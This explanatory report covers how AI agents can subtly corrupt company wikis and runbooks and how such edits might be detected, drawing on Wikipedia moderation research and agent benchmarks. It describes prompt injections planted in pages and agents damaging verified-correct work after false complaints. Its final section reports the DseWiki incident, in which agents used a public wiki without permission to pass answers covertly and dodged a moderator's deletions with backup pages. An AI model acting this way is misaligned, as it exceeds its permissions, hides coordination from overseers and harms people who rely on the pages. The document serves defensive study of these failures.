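# Detecting Subtle Corruption of Shared Knowledge Bases by AI Agents

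## How shared knowledge bases are edited and checked

A shared knowledge base is an editable set of pages that people or software rely on to be true. Companies use them to record what staff need to look up, such as how to restart a payment service, who qualifies for a refund, or what a database column means. Employees used to write nearly all of these pages, but many organizations now let AI agents edit them too. An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as opening a file, changing a line and saving it. An agent can make a page slightly wrong, either by mistake or because somebody steered it, and the next reader will probably act on the error. Such a change is hard to notice when it is small and looks like routine maintenance. The longest record of people trying to catch bad edits comes from Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia that volunteers have written and policed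 since 2001.

### Wikis, runbooks and documentation repositories

An internal wiki is a website whose pages employees can edit in the browser. Ward Cunningham put the first wiki online in 1995, and companies began to adopt the format in the early 2000s. Wikis rely more on making bad edits easy to correct than on preventing them, so almost anyone can change a page or undo someone else's change.

A runbook is a set of routine procedures for operating a computer system, such as starting it, stopping it or finding out why it has failed. It may be a wiki page or a file, and some companies turn its steps into scripts that run automatically. An error in a runbook can then quickly lead to a wrong action on the system.

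A documentation repository is a folder of text files, often stored next to the program code they describe, and kept in a version-control system such as Git, which stores every saved version. People usually change it through a pull request, a proposed set of changes that somebody else can inspect before merging it into the main copy. In *Harness engineering*, OpenAI engineer Ryan Lopopolo (2026) describes an extreme case in which the company's coding agent, Codex, wrote every file in a project, including the documentation. The team treats the documentation folder as its system of record, and a recurring "doc-gardening" agent looks for pages that no longer match the code and opens pull requests to fix them.

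In software development, agents commonly read and edit shared documentation. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, examined 33,097 pull requests that coding agents had opened on public projects and found that 41.5% changed documentation. In a separate set of 557 recorded working sessions, 316 involved documentation, and in 58.2% of those the agent both read and wrote it. AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md were among the files agents changed most often. These files tell agents how to work in a project, so one agent's edits become instructions for later agents. Gao and Chen saw no agent explicitly check code against the documentation, although their logs would not have shown a check made within the model's reasoning. Both datasets come from programming, where agents were adopted early, and the shares may be quite different for a personnel handbook.

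*Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026) argues that if each of a company's agents carries its own copy of the company's rules, the copies drift apart and the agents interpret them differently. It proposes a single shared reference layer under human governance. The drawback is that one wrong page then reaches every agent that consults it.

### An agent-maintained wiki

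*LLM Wiki*, published by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in April 2026, describes a widely copied design with three layers. The bottom layer holds raw sources, such as articles or meeting transcripts, which the agent reads but never alters. The next layer up is the wiki, a set of linked text pages that the agent writes and maintains. The third layer is a file of conventions for writing and maintaining those pages.

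When a new source arrives, the agent reads it, writes a summary page, revises the pages on related subjects and adds a line to a log. One source might affect 10 to 15 pages. When someone asks a question, the agent answers from the wiki and can save a good answer as a new page. It also periodically checks the whole wiki for contradictions and outdated claims. Karpathy prefers to add sources one at a time and read the updates, but allows for adding many at once with less supervision. For a company wiki that draws on chat threads and customer calls, he mentions human review only as a possibility.

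Wen and Ku (2026), in *Knowledge Compounding*, built a small system on this pattern, with one agent as the only writer, and asked it four related questions. To answer the third, the system searched the web and added five new facts to an existing page. It then answered the fourth by reading only that page. This reuse is the attraction of the design, but it could also let errors persist. The system didn't go back to the source for the fourth answer, so a wrong fact from the third would have carried over into it.

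In *Context2Agent Bench*, Devanathan, E and colleagues (2026) had agents build customer-support systems from simulated company records that mixed current rules with outdated drafts and superseded versions. Systems that first compiled the records into a wiki handled rule changes far better than systems that searched the raw documents, and cost half as much to run. Some designers have added safeguards. For example, the wiki template in *Beyond Memory* (2026) records who or what performed every action and includes a check meant to stop agents from filing projections as measured facts.

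### The life of one edit

Suppose a runbook tells the operator to wait 15 minutes before switching a database to its standby copy, and an agent changes the 15 to a 5.

When the agent saves the page, the wiki software stores the new version with the time and the account name, and keeps the old version. Anyone can then view the diff, which shows what changed between two saved versions. Here the diff is one line with one changed number. The agent may also have left an edit summary, a short note such as "update failover timing". The summary appears in the page's history, not on the page, and the software doesn't check whether it is accurate.

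The edit also appears in the recent-changes list, which shows the latest edits across the wiki. Wikipedia's help page *Help:Recent changes* recommends the list for finding mistakes and undoing vandalism. Readers can filter the list, and on some wikis they can hide edits labeled "minor" or "automated". This filter dates from a time when automated edits were mostly spelling fixes and link repairs. On a wiki where agents write the procedures, it could hide the edits that most need checking. Many wikis also offer watchlists, which alert people to changes on pages they follow.

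In patrolling, people check recent edits or new pages, sometimes with software that ranks the edits by how suspicious they look. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Jade user experience requirements for the site-wide patroller*, a planning note for a reviewing tool, describes a volunteer who guards the whole site against breaches of editorial guidelines and obvious vandalism, but does not necessarily check whether statements are true. The note sketches a typical user and reports no data, but a patroller of that kind would have no reason to question an edit that changed a 15 to a 5.

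If somebody does object, they revert the edit by restoring the earlier version. A revert is itself an edit, with its own diff and summary, and the bad version stays in the history. The time to revert is the interval between the bad edit and the revert, so it can be measured only for edits that somebody found. Reverting repairs only the page. By then, an operator may already have switched the database too early, and another agent may have copied the 5 into a second runbook.

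Wikipedia received about 7 million edits in January 2024, and editors reverted about 300,000 of them (roughly 4%), according to *HelloFresh* (2024), a benchmark that tests language models on real editorial decisions. Editors also revert each other in honest disagreements and miss some bad edits, so this figure does not measure the share of edits that are bad.

### Checking before and after publication

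On Wikipedia, most edits go live at once and people check them later. Internal wikis usually work the same way. In code review, a change waits in a pull request until someone approves it. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) describes the benefits and drawbacks of each approach. Checking afterwards keeps pages current and rewards contributors immediately, but every bad edit is visible for at least a while and some go unnoticed. Checking beforehand can stop a bad edit before anyone reads it, but it takes up reviewers' time, and the wait may discourage contributors.

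Wikipedia has tried checking edits both before and after publication. Its FlaggedRevs system holds back edits by untrusted users, typically people without accounts or with very new ones, and shows readers the latest approved version until a trusted user has reviewed the change. *Challenges in Restructuring Community-based Moderation* (2024) recounts that German Wikipedia was the first edition to deploy it, in 2008. Tran and colleagues studied 17 language editions that used the system and found it very effective at keeping low-quality edits out of sight. It discouraged some users without accounts, but its effects on the amount and quality of contributions were moderate at most. Checking edits before publication therefore seems to harm a wiki less than many communities had feared.

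This result may not carry over to agents, because an approval step helps only if someone reads the change. On Lopopolo's team, people may review pull requests but do not have to, and agents often merge their own. He argues that agents produce far more than people can read, so "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that the policy would be irresponsible where output is low. His argument works best for errors that are easy to notice, such as those that make a test fail. The team's automated checks and its doc-gardening agent can catch a page that the code contradicts, but nothing in the code would contradict a wrong sentence about whom to phone during an outage.

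Public projects show a similar decline in human attention. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study by Duma and colleagues in which many AI-generated pull requests received no review and automated agents did much of the reviewing on the rest. *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (Yamasaki, Joshua and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,478 documentation pull requests from agents and 519 from people, in well-known projects already known to use agents. In 41 of 119 files that a person had edited after an agent, the person deleted nothing. This does not establish neglect, because the researchers counted deleted lines and did not look at review comments, so they could not distinguish a careful reader who found nothing wrong from someone who never checked the agent's text.

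### Four measures of a check

A check can be a patroller, an approval step or a program. Each flags some edits and passes the others. The table shows a made-up example with 100 edits, 10 of them corrupt.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt edits | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Sound edits | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all edits that are corrupt before any check, here 10 in 100, or 10%. The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of corrupt edits that the check catches, here 6 of 10, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of sound edits that the check flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged edits that are corrupt, here 6 of 15, or 40%.

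Precision depends heavily on the base rate. With base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false positive rate *f*,

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If only 1% of edits are corrupt, the same check catches 6 of the 10 corrupt edits in every 1,000 and wrongly flags 99 of the 990 sound ones, so its precision drops to about 6%. Its detection and false-alarm rates are the same as before, but a reviewer must open about 17 flagged edits to find one that is corrupt, and may well stop opening them.

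Someone running a live wiki sees much less than the table shows. Reviewers can inspect the 15 flagged edits and calculate the precision, but they can't calculate the detection rate without knowing about the 4 missed edits among the 85 that nobody questioned. A log of reverts leaves out the missed edits too.

What counts as corrupt also matters. PAN's *Wikipedia Vandalism Detection 2010* competition asked entrants to automatically separate ill-intentioned edits from well-intentioned ones. By that standard, an agent's honest mistake in a runbook is a regular edit. For an organization, the effect on the page is the better test, because following a bad runbook causes the same database failure whatever the editor meant. The competition also barred detectors from using later edits to the same article, a rule that remains useful because that information isn't available when an edit arrives.

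### How Wikipedia differs from a company wiki

The most obvious difference is the number of readers. Wikipedia is among the most visited websites, and any reader who spots an error can fix it. A runbook for a service that seldom fails may go unread for months, and the next person to read it will probably be dealing with an outage and have little time to question whether 5 minutes is right.

Wikipedia also works from public sources. Its rules require a reliable source for any claim that someone contests or is likely to contest, and *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) describes human and automated patrollers who look for missing references, dead links and banned publications. Someone who doesn't know the subject can do much of that work. The source for a company page may instead be a chat thread, a meeting or the memory of an engineer who has since left.

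Company wikis also differ from Wikipedia in who edits them. Wikipedia's editors are mostly strangers to one another, so FlaggedRevs holds back edits based on how established the account is. On a company wiki, everyone has an account and a reason to be there, and the agent works under credentials the company issued, so a filter based on trust would let the agent's edits through.

Volunteers patrol Wikipedia's edits because they care about the site, whereas in most companies patrolling is nobody's job. Tran and colleagues point out that large Wikipedia editions, such as the English one, have enough people to fight vandalism and build tools for detecting it, while smaller editions may not have the resources. A company wiki is probably more like a small edition, and agents increase the number of edits without increasing the number of people who read them.

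Companies do have some advantages. They can ask the author of an edit what it was for, inspect the agent's logs, or compare a page with the system it describes.

These differences determine which Wikipedia results apply to a company's knowledge base. Findings about what a reviewer can see in a diff should apply almost unchanged, because diffs are the same in both places. How quickly errors disappear depends on readers and patrollers, so a company with little-read pages should expect to correct errors more slowly. Findings that rely on telling newcomers from regulars apply least well, because a company's own agent is one of the regulars.

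## What makes a corrupt edit subtle

An edit is subtle corruption if it makes a page false or misleading, can harm someone who relies on the page, is small, and looks like the ordinary edits that page receives. Without any one of these conditions, the definition would also cover a different problem, which usually needs a different check.

### The four conditions

Without the first condition, the definition would include harmful true statements. In September 2018, somebody added the home addresses of three US senators to their Wikipedia articles. An agent that pastes a working password into a runbook does something similar. Both edits are leaks, and checking the page against the facts would never catch them because the page is accurate. The condition includes "misleading" as well as "false" because a page containing only true sentences can still lead a reader to a false conclusion.

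Harm depends on what people use the page for. If an agent changes the year in which a team adopted a database from 2019 to 2018, the page is now false, but probably nobody will act on it. Wikipedia's hoax guideline, *Do not create hoaxes*, lists harms that false pages have caused, including public embarrassment, reprinted books and lost points on school assignments, and warns that errors on medical topics could kill. Harm also matters when measuring detection. Suppose a wiki has hundreds of trivial slips and a few wrong safety limits. A check that caught every slip and missed every wrong limit would have an excellent detection rate if all errors counted equally.

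A corrupt edit is small if the part that does the damage is small, however long the diff is. When an agent rewrites a whole runbook around a wrong procedure, the corrupt change is large, and a reviewer has many sentences to compare with what they already know. An agent that alters one number while reformatting 300 lines has made a small corrupt change, which may be harder to catch. Agents that maintain wikis routinely make long edits that mix formatting and content changes.

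An edit that doesn't resemble ordinary ones is open vandalism, such as an obscenity in place of the waiting time. Wikipedia's essay on obvious vandalism uses "obvious" only for cases that no reasonable person could dispute. It puts deliberate changes to a person's height or age, or to sports statistics, in a separate group because they take investigation to detect. Open vandalism can still harm an operator who needs the number during an outage, but the operator can see that the page is broken and ask someone. O'Reilly's *Chapter 7. Dealing with Vandalism and Spam*, from a handbook for Wikipedia editors, distinguishes obvious vandalism, which makes readers doubt the page, from subtle vandalism, which can mislead them.

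Whether an edit looks ordinary depends on the page. A changed phone number is routine on an on-call roster but odd on a page that nobody has edited for four years.

### Outdated text, invented pages and planted instructions

A page can become wrong without a corrupt edit if someone changes the system it describes and doesn't update the page. In March 2026, Amazon said that one of several recent outages on its shopping site involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon gave this account to rebut press coverage. Fortune (2026) reports that the Financial Times had seen an internal Amazon document that named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that this reference was deleted before the meeting the document was prepared for. If Amazon's version is right, a reviewer who read every edit to that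 wiki would probably have found nothing wrong. Finding stale pages requires regularly comparing them with the systems they describe. Outdated text can also lead to a subtly corrupt edit that a reviewer could catch, such as when an agent reads an old design document and "corrects" a current number back to the old one.

*Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) distinguishes hoax articles, which are about people, things or events that do not exist, from hoax facts, which are false statements about real ones. An article on "Balboa Creole French", an imaginary language of Balboa Island in California, is a hoax article. The claim that the journalist John Seigenthaler was thought to have been directly involved in the Kennedy assassinations is a hoax fact. The paper covers 21,218 hoax articles but no hoax facts, because Wikipedia's editors can flag a whole article as a hoax but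 have no way to tag one false statement in a mostly correct page. Its statistics, including those on how long hoaxes last, therefore describe invented articles and not small changes to real pages, such as an altered line in a runbook.

A hoax article also leaves clues that a hoax fact does not. Kumar and colleagues found that other articles seldom mention the subject of a hoax before the hoax appears, and that its creator has often registered an account just to write it. A hoax fact sits in a page that other pages already link to, and readers trust it as they trust the rest of the page. *News and notes* (2014), in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, the Signpost, reports that a made-up statement about Amelia Bedelia, a character in children's books, stood for more than five years. Many people noticed the statement, but nobody suspected it, and it was discovered only through a confession.

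A prompt injection is text that someone writes for a model to obey, such as an instruction for any agent that reads the page to send the customer list to an outside address. It can work even when every statement on the page is true. A person who saw it would usually find it strange, but an attacker can hide it. Wikipedia's vandalism policy has a category for harmful text that appears only when someone opens the page for editing (Vaseva's *Add notes on vandalism* copies much of an older version of the policy).

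The line between a wrong step and an injection is blurry in runbooks, because runbooks consist of instructions that agents may carry out. A wrong step does harm by being wrong, so a reviewer can catch it by comparing it with the correct procedure. To find an injection, the reviewer has to look for commands that don't belong to the procedure at all.

### Five changes to one runbook

The runbook with the 15-minute wait can serve for harder cases. Suppose it covers a database of customer orders and reads like this:

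1. Try a restart first. Restarting the main copy clears most faults.
2. If the main copy is still down, wait 15 minutes. (Source: review of the March outage.)
3. Check how far the standby copy is behind. If it is more than 60 seconds behind, do not switch. Phone the database engineer.
4. Switch to the standby copy.
5. Confirm that new orders are arriving.

Suppose also that the main copy usually recovers by itself within about ten minutes, and that switching to the standby loses any orders that have not yet reached it.

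Suppose an agent changes the timeout from 15 to 5. Operators will switch during outages that would have ended on their own, and they may lose orders each time. This edit clearly meets all four conditions. GreyWyvern's *Number vandals at Wikipedia*, a personal blog post, explains that readers let such changes pass because they come to learn something rather than to verify it, and they can't question a number without already knowing the subject or doing research. The post also contends that false numbers survive longer than other factual errors. It supports this with an anecdote, though the mechanism is plausible.

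Next, an agent deletes the exception in step 3, from "If it is" to the end, and writes "condense" in the edit summary. Every remaining sentence is true, but the page is now misleading, because anyone who follows it will switch in the one situation where they must not. On most days the standby is up to date, so the shortened procedure works and its users see no sign of trouble. Under Wikipedia's policy, removing text is not vandalism if the editor gives a serious explanation or the reason is apparent from the text. Many deletions are improvements, and "condense" would be a fair description of most of them.

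The third change moves the sentence "Restarting the main copy clears most faults" from step 1 to the end of step 5. The sentence is still true, but an operator who has switched to the standby and finds no orders arriving will now read it as the next thing to try. If the old main copy comes back while the standby is running, both may accept orders, leaving the company with two sets of records that disagree. A reviewer who only checks whether each sentence is true will pass this edit, because the error is in the sentence's position.

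A swapped source is harder to classify. Suppose the agent replaces the outage review in step 2 with a link to a chat message in which a colleague recalls that the wait was 15 minutes. The number is still right, and the message weakly supports it. Nobody who follows the page today is harmed, so this edit alone falls just outside the definition. But the review explained why the wait was 15 minutes and the chat message doesn't, so a later corrupt edit that changes the wait to 5 minutes will meet less resistance. If the new source doesn't cover this database, or gives a different figure, the swap falls inside the definition, because the page then cites a source that doesn't support its number.

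Finally, suppose an agent makes ten edits to a page over two months. One changes "do not switch" to "avoid switching". Another changes "phone the database engineer" to "consider phoning the database engineer". A third adds, correctly, that most switches go smoothly, and the other seven are similar. Each edit has a decent reason, usually brevity or a friendlier tone. By the tenth, the page makes switching sound routine, and a tired operator will do it too readily.

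A reviewer who sees the ten diffs one by one may approve them all. Comparing the first version with the last, which any wiki can do, reveals the slant. None of the ten edits is corrupt alone; the corrupt change is the whole run, so a count of corrupt edits should include the run once. Wikipedia's disruptive editing guideline similarly defines disruption as a pattern, which may extend over a long time and many articles, and lets administrators block people who persistently disrupt the encyclopedia "knowingly or unknowingly".

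### Effect and intent

None of the five cases includes the agent's intent. If the agent misread a source and believed the 5 was correct, the edit still meets all four conditions. An honest error can therefore cause subtle corruption.

Wikipedia's vandalism policy covers only editing "deliberately intended to obstruct or defeat the project's purpose", so a good-faith effort to improve the encyclopedia is not vandalism, however misguided. Editors are supposed to distinguish between helpful edits, harmful but well-meant edits, and vandalism. Under "sneaky vandalism", which newer versions call subtle vandalism, the policy lists plausible misinformation and minor alterations of facts. The hoax guideline describes a hoax as a less obvious form of vandalism. Both categories require intent to deceive, so whether an altered number counts as subtle vandalism depends on why the editor changed it.

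On Wikipedia, labeling an edit "vandalism" leads to warnings and blocks, and according to the policy, well-meaning editors become less receptive to advice when others call their work vandalism. Some bad edits are only newcomers' tests, according to Wikipedia's page on cleaning up vandalism. These are sensible rules about how to treat people, but they are a poor guide to which pages need repair, because an honest mistake does the same damage.

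Intent is also hard to establish. In *Characterizing Online Vandalism*, Champion (2020) classed 141 of 1,100 Wikipedia edits as vandalism, meaning damaging edits that did not seem constructive in purpose and were not part of a running dispute. In one, somebody changed two letters of a word in a long quotation, which altered its meaning. The change stood from February to November 2013, and every primary source Champion consulted contradicted it. Yet a person fixing what looked like a typing error could have produced the same diff. In another, somebody edited a broadcaster's biography to say he had been shot dead at home, when news reports described a death in hospital after an illness. The edit summary called this a "minor spelling error". The evidence of bad faith is much stronger here, but most of it comes from the false summary rather than the changed sentence. Champion coded all the edits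 alone, so the study can't show how often a second reader would have judged the motives differently.

A diff doesn't prove what effect an edit will have or why the agent made it, but someone can investigate the effect. A database engineer can say whether 5 minutes is long enough. If asked why it chose 5, the agent may not give the real reason.

A check that looks for intent will also tend to miss the edits that most need catching, because a subtle edit nearly always has a plausible good-faith explanation, which is much of what makes it subtle. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) tested a system of debating language models on 100 edits from the PAN vandalism competition. It supplied Wikipedia's policy and, faithful to that policy, instructed the model to vote that an edit was not vandalism when a good-faith explanation was plausible. An organization that used the same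 instruction for its runbooks would be instructing its checker to approve the 5.

*ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2019) describes a Wikipedia scoring service that used one model to predict whether an edit was damaging and another to predict whether its author had acted in good faith. With separate scores, a patroller can revert a harmful edit and still be kind to the newcomer who made it.

Intent matters once somebody finds a corrupt edit, because an editor who corrupts one page on purpose has probably tampered with others. Kumar and colleagues found that when other articles mentioned the subject of a hoax in advance, the mentions tended to appear shortly before the hoax and came from anonymous users, who may well have been the hoaxers. Wikipedia's policy describes sneaky vandals who use several accounts at once, or who make two bad edits and revert only one so that the page looks repaired.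 A reviewer who restores the 15 and moves on could easily miss a second corrupt edit, in the outage review that the runbook cites.

With agents, however, that wider search is worthwhile whatever the motive. An agent that took a wrong fact from one source may have written it into a dozen pages in good faith. A malicious outsider may not appear in the edit history, because they can plant a false figure in a document that the agent later summarizes accurately. Reviewers need to trace both the agent's other edits and the source it worked from.

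Intent matters because a deliberate editor can adapt to checks. Champion suggests that serial vandals may learn from the community's response and adjust, although the study assessed each edit separately and did not test this. If a check catches 60% of the numbers an agent misreads this month, it should catch about the same share next month, provided that the agent and its work stay the same. But a deliberate editor who notices that reviewers question changed numbers can start deleting exceptions instead. A detection rate measured on honest mistakes may therefore greatly overstate how often a check will catch an editor who is trying to get past it.

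## What AI agents have done to documents and wikis

Most of the evidence on how agents damage documents concerns unintentional mistakes. Researchers gave agents correct material to work on and measured what went wrong. In 2026, agents also edited public wikis without permission, and some of those edits are recorded in detail. None of the tests or incidents below is a real case of deliberate, subtle corruption of a company's internal wiki.

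### Damage over repeated edits

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how much of a document survives when a language model edits it repeatedly. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields of work, including accounting, recipes, crystallography and music notation. Each of the 310 work environments contains a real document of roughly 1,500 to 4,000 words, five to ten editing tasks, and some related documents that the tasks don't require.

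Checking thousands of edited documents by hand would have been expensive, so the researchers paired every task with its reverse. In one pair, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into files by expense type, then, in a new session, merges them back into a single ledger in date order. If the model made no mistakes, the merged ledger would match the original, so any difference in content counts as damage. Each round trip starts with the document the previous one produced, and ten round trips make 20 edits.

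For each field, the researchers wrote a program that breaks a document into its parts and compares them with the parts of the original. In a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, while writing 0.2 kg instead of 200 g makes no difference. The score after *k* edits is

score(*k*) = sim(*s*, *s*′),

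where *s* is the original document, *s*′ is the version that remains after *k*/2 round trips, and sim is the comparison program's result, from 0% for nothing preserved to 100% for everything.

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. The table shows the three best and, for contrast, GPT 4o, a much older model. The last column gives the share of runs in which the document lost 10 points or more in at least one round trip, which Laban and colleagues call a critical failure.

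| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 10 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a critical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

After 20 edits, the three best models had lost an average of 25% on a weighted score, and the average loss across all 19 models was 50%. A 25% loss on this score doesn't mean that a quarter of the sentences were false.

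The damage was also uneven. Critical failures caused between 81% and 86% of the three best models' losses, and in other rounds the models often returned the document almost intact. A short trial could therefore easily mislead someone deciding whether to trust an agent. Only 6.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had a critical failure in the first round trip, so a careful check of the first job would usually find nothing seriously wrong. By the tenth round trip, more than a third of the runs had suffered at least one critical failure.

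Weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas the best models mostly kept it but introduced errors. A program that counts a runbook's steps before and after an edit would therefore catch much of the damage done by a weaker model, but it would miss a stronger model's change from 15 to 5.

A reviewer may miss a 10-point loss because the tasks involve rewriting most of the document, so nearly every line of the diff shows changes. Asking another model to compare the versions may not help much. Laban and colleagues tried replacing their comparison programs with general-purpose methods, including GPT 5.4 as a judge, and none explained more than a quarter of the variation in the scores. An organization that plans to use a model to check whether a rewritten page still means the same thing should first test the model on that task.

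Longer documents were damaged more. GPT 5.4's final score was 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) and 59.9% on documents ten times as long. Irrelevant documents also lowered its final score by 6 points. When the researchers extended the test to 100 edits, its score fell below 60% and was still declining.

Wiki agents normally use tools to open, search and change files. In this test, tools made results slightly worse, although they might be expected to protect text the agent doesn't need to touch. Four GPT models lost about 6 more points on average with tools than without them, and GPT 5.4 lost 3 more. The set-up was basic, though, and a better-designed agent might preserve more.

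The 25% figure doesn't predict how much damage agents would do to a company wiki, because most of the tasks were much harder than changing one line. The models did better on local changes than on reorganizing a whole document, so an agent that corrects a phone number is probably fairly safe, but merging three overlapping runbooks is the kind of work they did badly. Results also varied by field. The models were much better at code, and 17 of the 19 preserved Python files almost perfectly, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields. This uneven pattern of damage seems more likely than the average to carry over to wikis.

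These scores also describe models available in April 2026. The final score rose from 14.7% for the November 2024 version of GPT 4o to 71.5% for the March 2026 GPT 5.4, so newer models probably preserve more.

### Needless edits and missed updates

In DELEGATE-52, the model receives instructions on what to change, but an agent that maintains a wiki often has to decide first whether a page needs changing. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested that decision on the user documentation of open-source software projects. Each agent received a project's files along with either a code change or a report that something was missing from the documentation, and could edit the documentation or leave it alone. Of the benchmark's 292 cases, 205 called for an edit and 87 did not.

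The main results come from 117 cases that the researchers kept private. The documentation needed an update in 82 of them and did not in the other 35.

| Model | Updates missed (of 82) | Needless edits (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 15 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 7 | 14 |
| GLM 5.2 | 13 | 6 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 16 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17 | 5 |

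The agents that missed the fewest updates generally made the most needless edits. GPT-5.5 rarely left a page out of date but edited most of the pages that needed no changes. Claude Opus 4.8 left those pages alone far more often but missed about a fifth of the necessary updates. Needless edits can be accurate, but they give reviewers more to read, and each one could introduce an error into text that was fine. A missed update leaves the page out of date and produces no diff to review.

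When the agents did edit, their edits were often plausible but incomplete. Liu and colleagues audited 1,267 edits and found that only 6.1% contained made-up content, but 36.6% contained technical inaccuracies and 45.5% left a gap that could stop a reader from completing the task. A check for made-up content, such as commands that don't exist, would miss most of these problems.

The agents' logs suggest how some of the errors arose. In about a third of the cases, an agent missed the decisive evidence and filled the gap with a reasonable guess. Such guesses can easily cause subtle corruption because they look like what belongs on the page. In 30.1% of the cases, the agent updated the first suitable page it found and left other affected pages stale. A reviewer might then approve a correct diff without realizing that two pages now contradict each other.

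These agents could not use the internet, and they had only one attempt at each task. A company's agent might be able to ask an engineer instead of guessing. The lead author works at Promptless, which sells documentation tools, so the company has a commercial interest in how well general-purpose agents do this work. The project maintainers reviewed 42 cases and agreed with the benchmark in 41 of them on whether an update was needed, which offers some reassurance about the benchmark.

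### Correct work and false complaints

An agent can also damage a page it previously got right. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when somebody wrongly blames an agent's finished work for a later problem. Their benchmark, CAVE-Bench, has 365 tasks. Every scored run starts from work that the researchers have verified as correct. The agent then receives a message that criticizes the work without saying how to fix it.

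In one task, an infrastructure manager blames a website's certificate setting for a security error. The files show that someone approved the setting and why, but the information needed to settle the matter is on an outside provider's dashboard, which the agent can't open. The safe response is to keep the setting and ask for evidence. In a run that Mao and colleagues describe, the agent removed the setting even though it had found that no replacement certificate was available and recognized that the removal would disable secure connections.

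The researchers measured harm by running the events that depended on the work. For the certificate, they replayed 60 attempts to connect to the site. All 60 succeeded with the approved setting and failed without it, so this part of the result does not depend on judging the agent's reasoning.

MiniMax-M2.7 did worst of the 14 models, damaging correct work in 60% of its runs. Weaker models tended to accept the blame and then make a harmful change. Stronger models often found evidence supporting the existing work but damaged it anyway. In those cases, the agent's log may contain a good argument against the edit that a reviewer would miss by reading only the diff.

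The published examples involve code and configuration, but the same could happen on a wiki. Suppose someone comments on the runbook that the 15-minute wait made last night's outage worse. The agent can't check this because it has no access to the outage data. If it changes the 15 to a 5, it can truthfully write in the edit summary that a colleague reported a problem, which would make the edit look better justified than most. The commenter may be mistaken, or may be using the agent to introduce an error into a page they don't have permission to edit.

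The most dangerous false claims in the study included those in a project's shared files and those made with authority. Errors in files such as AGENTS.md, which agents read for instructions, can therefore be especially harmful.

Making agents more stubborn is risky because many real complaints are correct. Every accusation in CAVE-Bench is false and no local check can settle it, so the benchmark does not measure how often an agent would wrongly refuse a good correction. Mao and colleagues found that a control on the agent's actions reduced the replayed harm by 74%, but the control relied on signals from the benchmark, and an organization would have to find its own equivalents.

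### The DseWiki incident

In the 2026 incidents, agents wrote to sites that nobody had asked them to edit. One was DseWiki, a wiki for German-speaking software developers that was about 25 years old and had become largely inactive. OpenAI agents working on timed research questions began to use it as a message board, mostly to pass each other answers.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, gives a timeline based on the investigation by Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. The agents started posting lists of links on May 24. A human moderator noticed on June 2 and cleaned up what looked like spam. Activity surged on June 16, and the agents made about 13,000 edits over the following week. By June 19 they had noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and they began saving backup copies under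 names that started with "ZZZ". Activity dropped to zero on June 22, presumably because OpenAI stopped the agents, but a last burst followed on July 1 and 2.

The researchers published their findings on September 4, nine weeks after the last edits. OpenAI acknowledged the incident the next day, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). Willison quotes an earlier Reuters story in which two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI officials had known for weeks.

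The German wiki's moderator took nine days to find a problem and was deleting the edits in June. Outside researchers didn't work out that AI agents had made them until late August, and a public explanation came about three months after the first posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports that nobody noticed until late August, which can't be right about the edits themselves. The moderator could remove the pages without knowing where they came from, but anyone who wanted to stop more from appearing would have needed to know.

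Published counts of the agents' edits range from about 13,000 to 18,000, mainly because they cover different things. The 13,000 figure covers a single week. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) counts 14,591 saved revisions on 4,579 pages in DseWiki's archived history. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* gives the investigators' figures of roughly 17,000 suspected agent edits on DseWiki and about 18,000 posts on all the sites they examined. The archive is missing some of the attempted edits, which probably explains much of the gap between 14,591 and 17,000. The appropriate count for work with the surviving text is therefore 14,591, while about 17,000 is the best estimate of the agents' total activity on DseWiki.

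The archive lists 3,103 user names, but Lütje estimates that there were roughly a thousand agents. By that estimate, a moderator who counted user names would have overestimated the number of agents about threefold. Lütje also found 537 revisions in which agents wrote about their own termination and none in which they discussed whether their actions were allowed.

The investigators combined several clues to connect the activity to OpenAI. Some accounts had names such as "OpenAIResearcher", and 98.5% of the suspected edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's cloud service, eSecurity Planet reports. The investigators also found related traffic from OpenAI's own web-fetching service. The account names and addresses are weak evidence on their own, because anybody can choose a name and many companies rent Microsoft's servers, but the clues are much stronger together.

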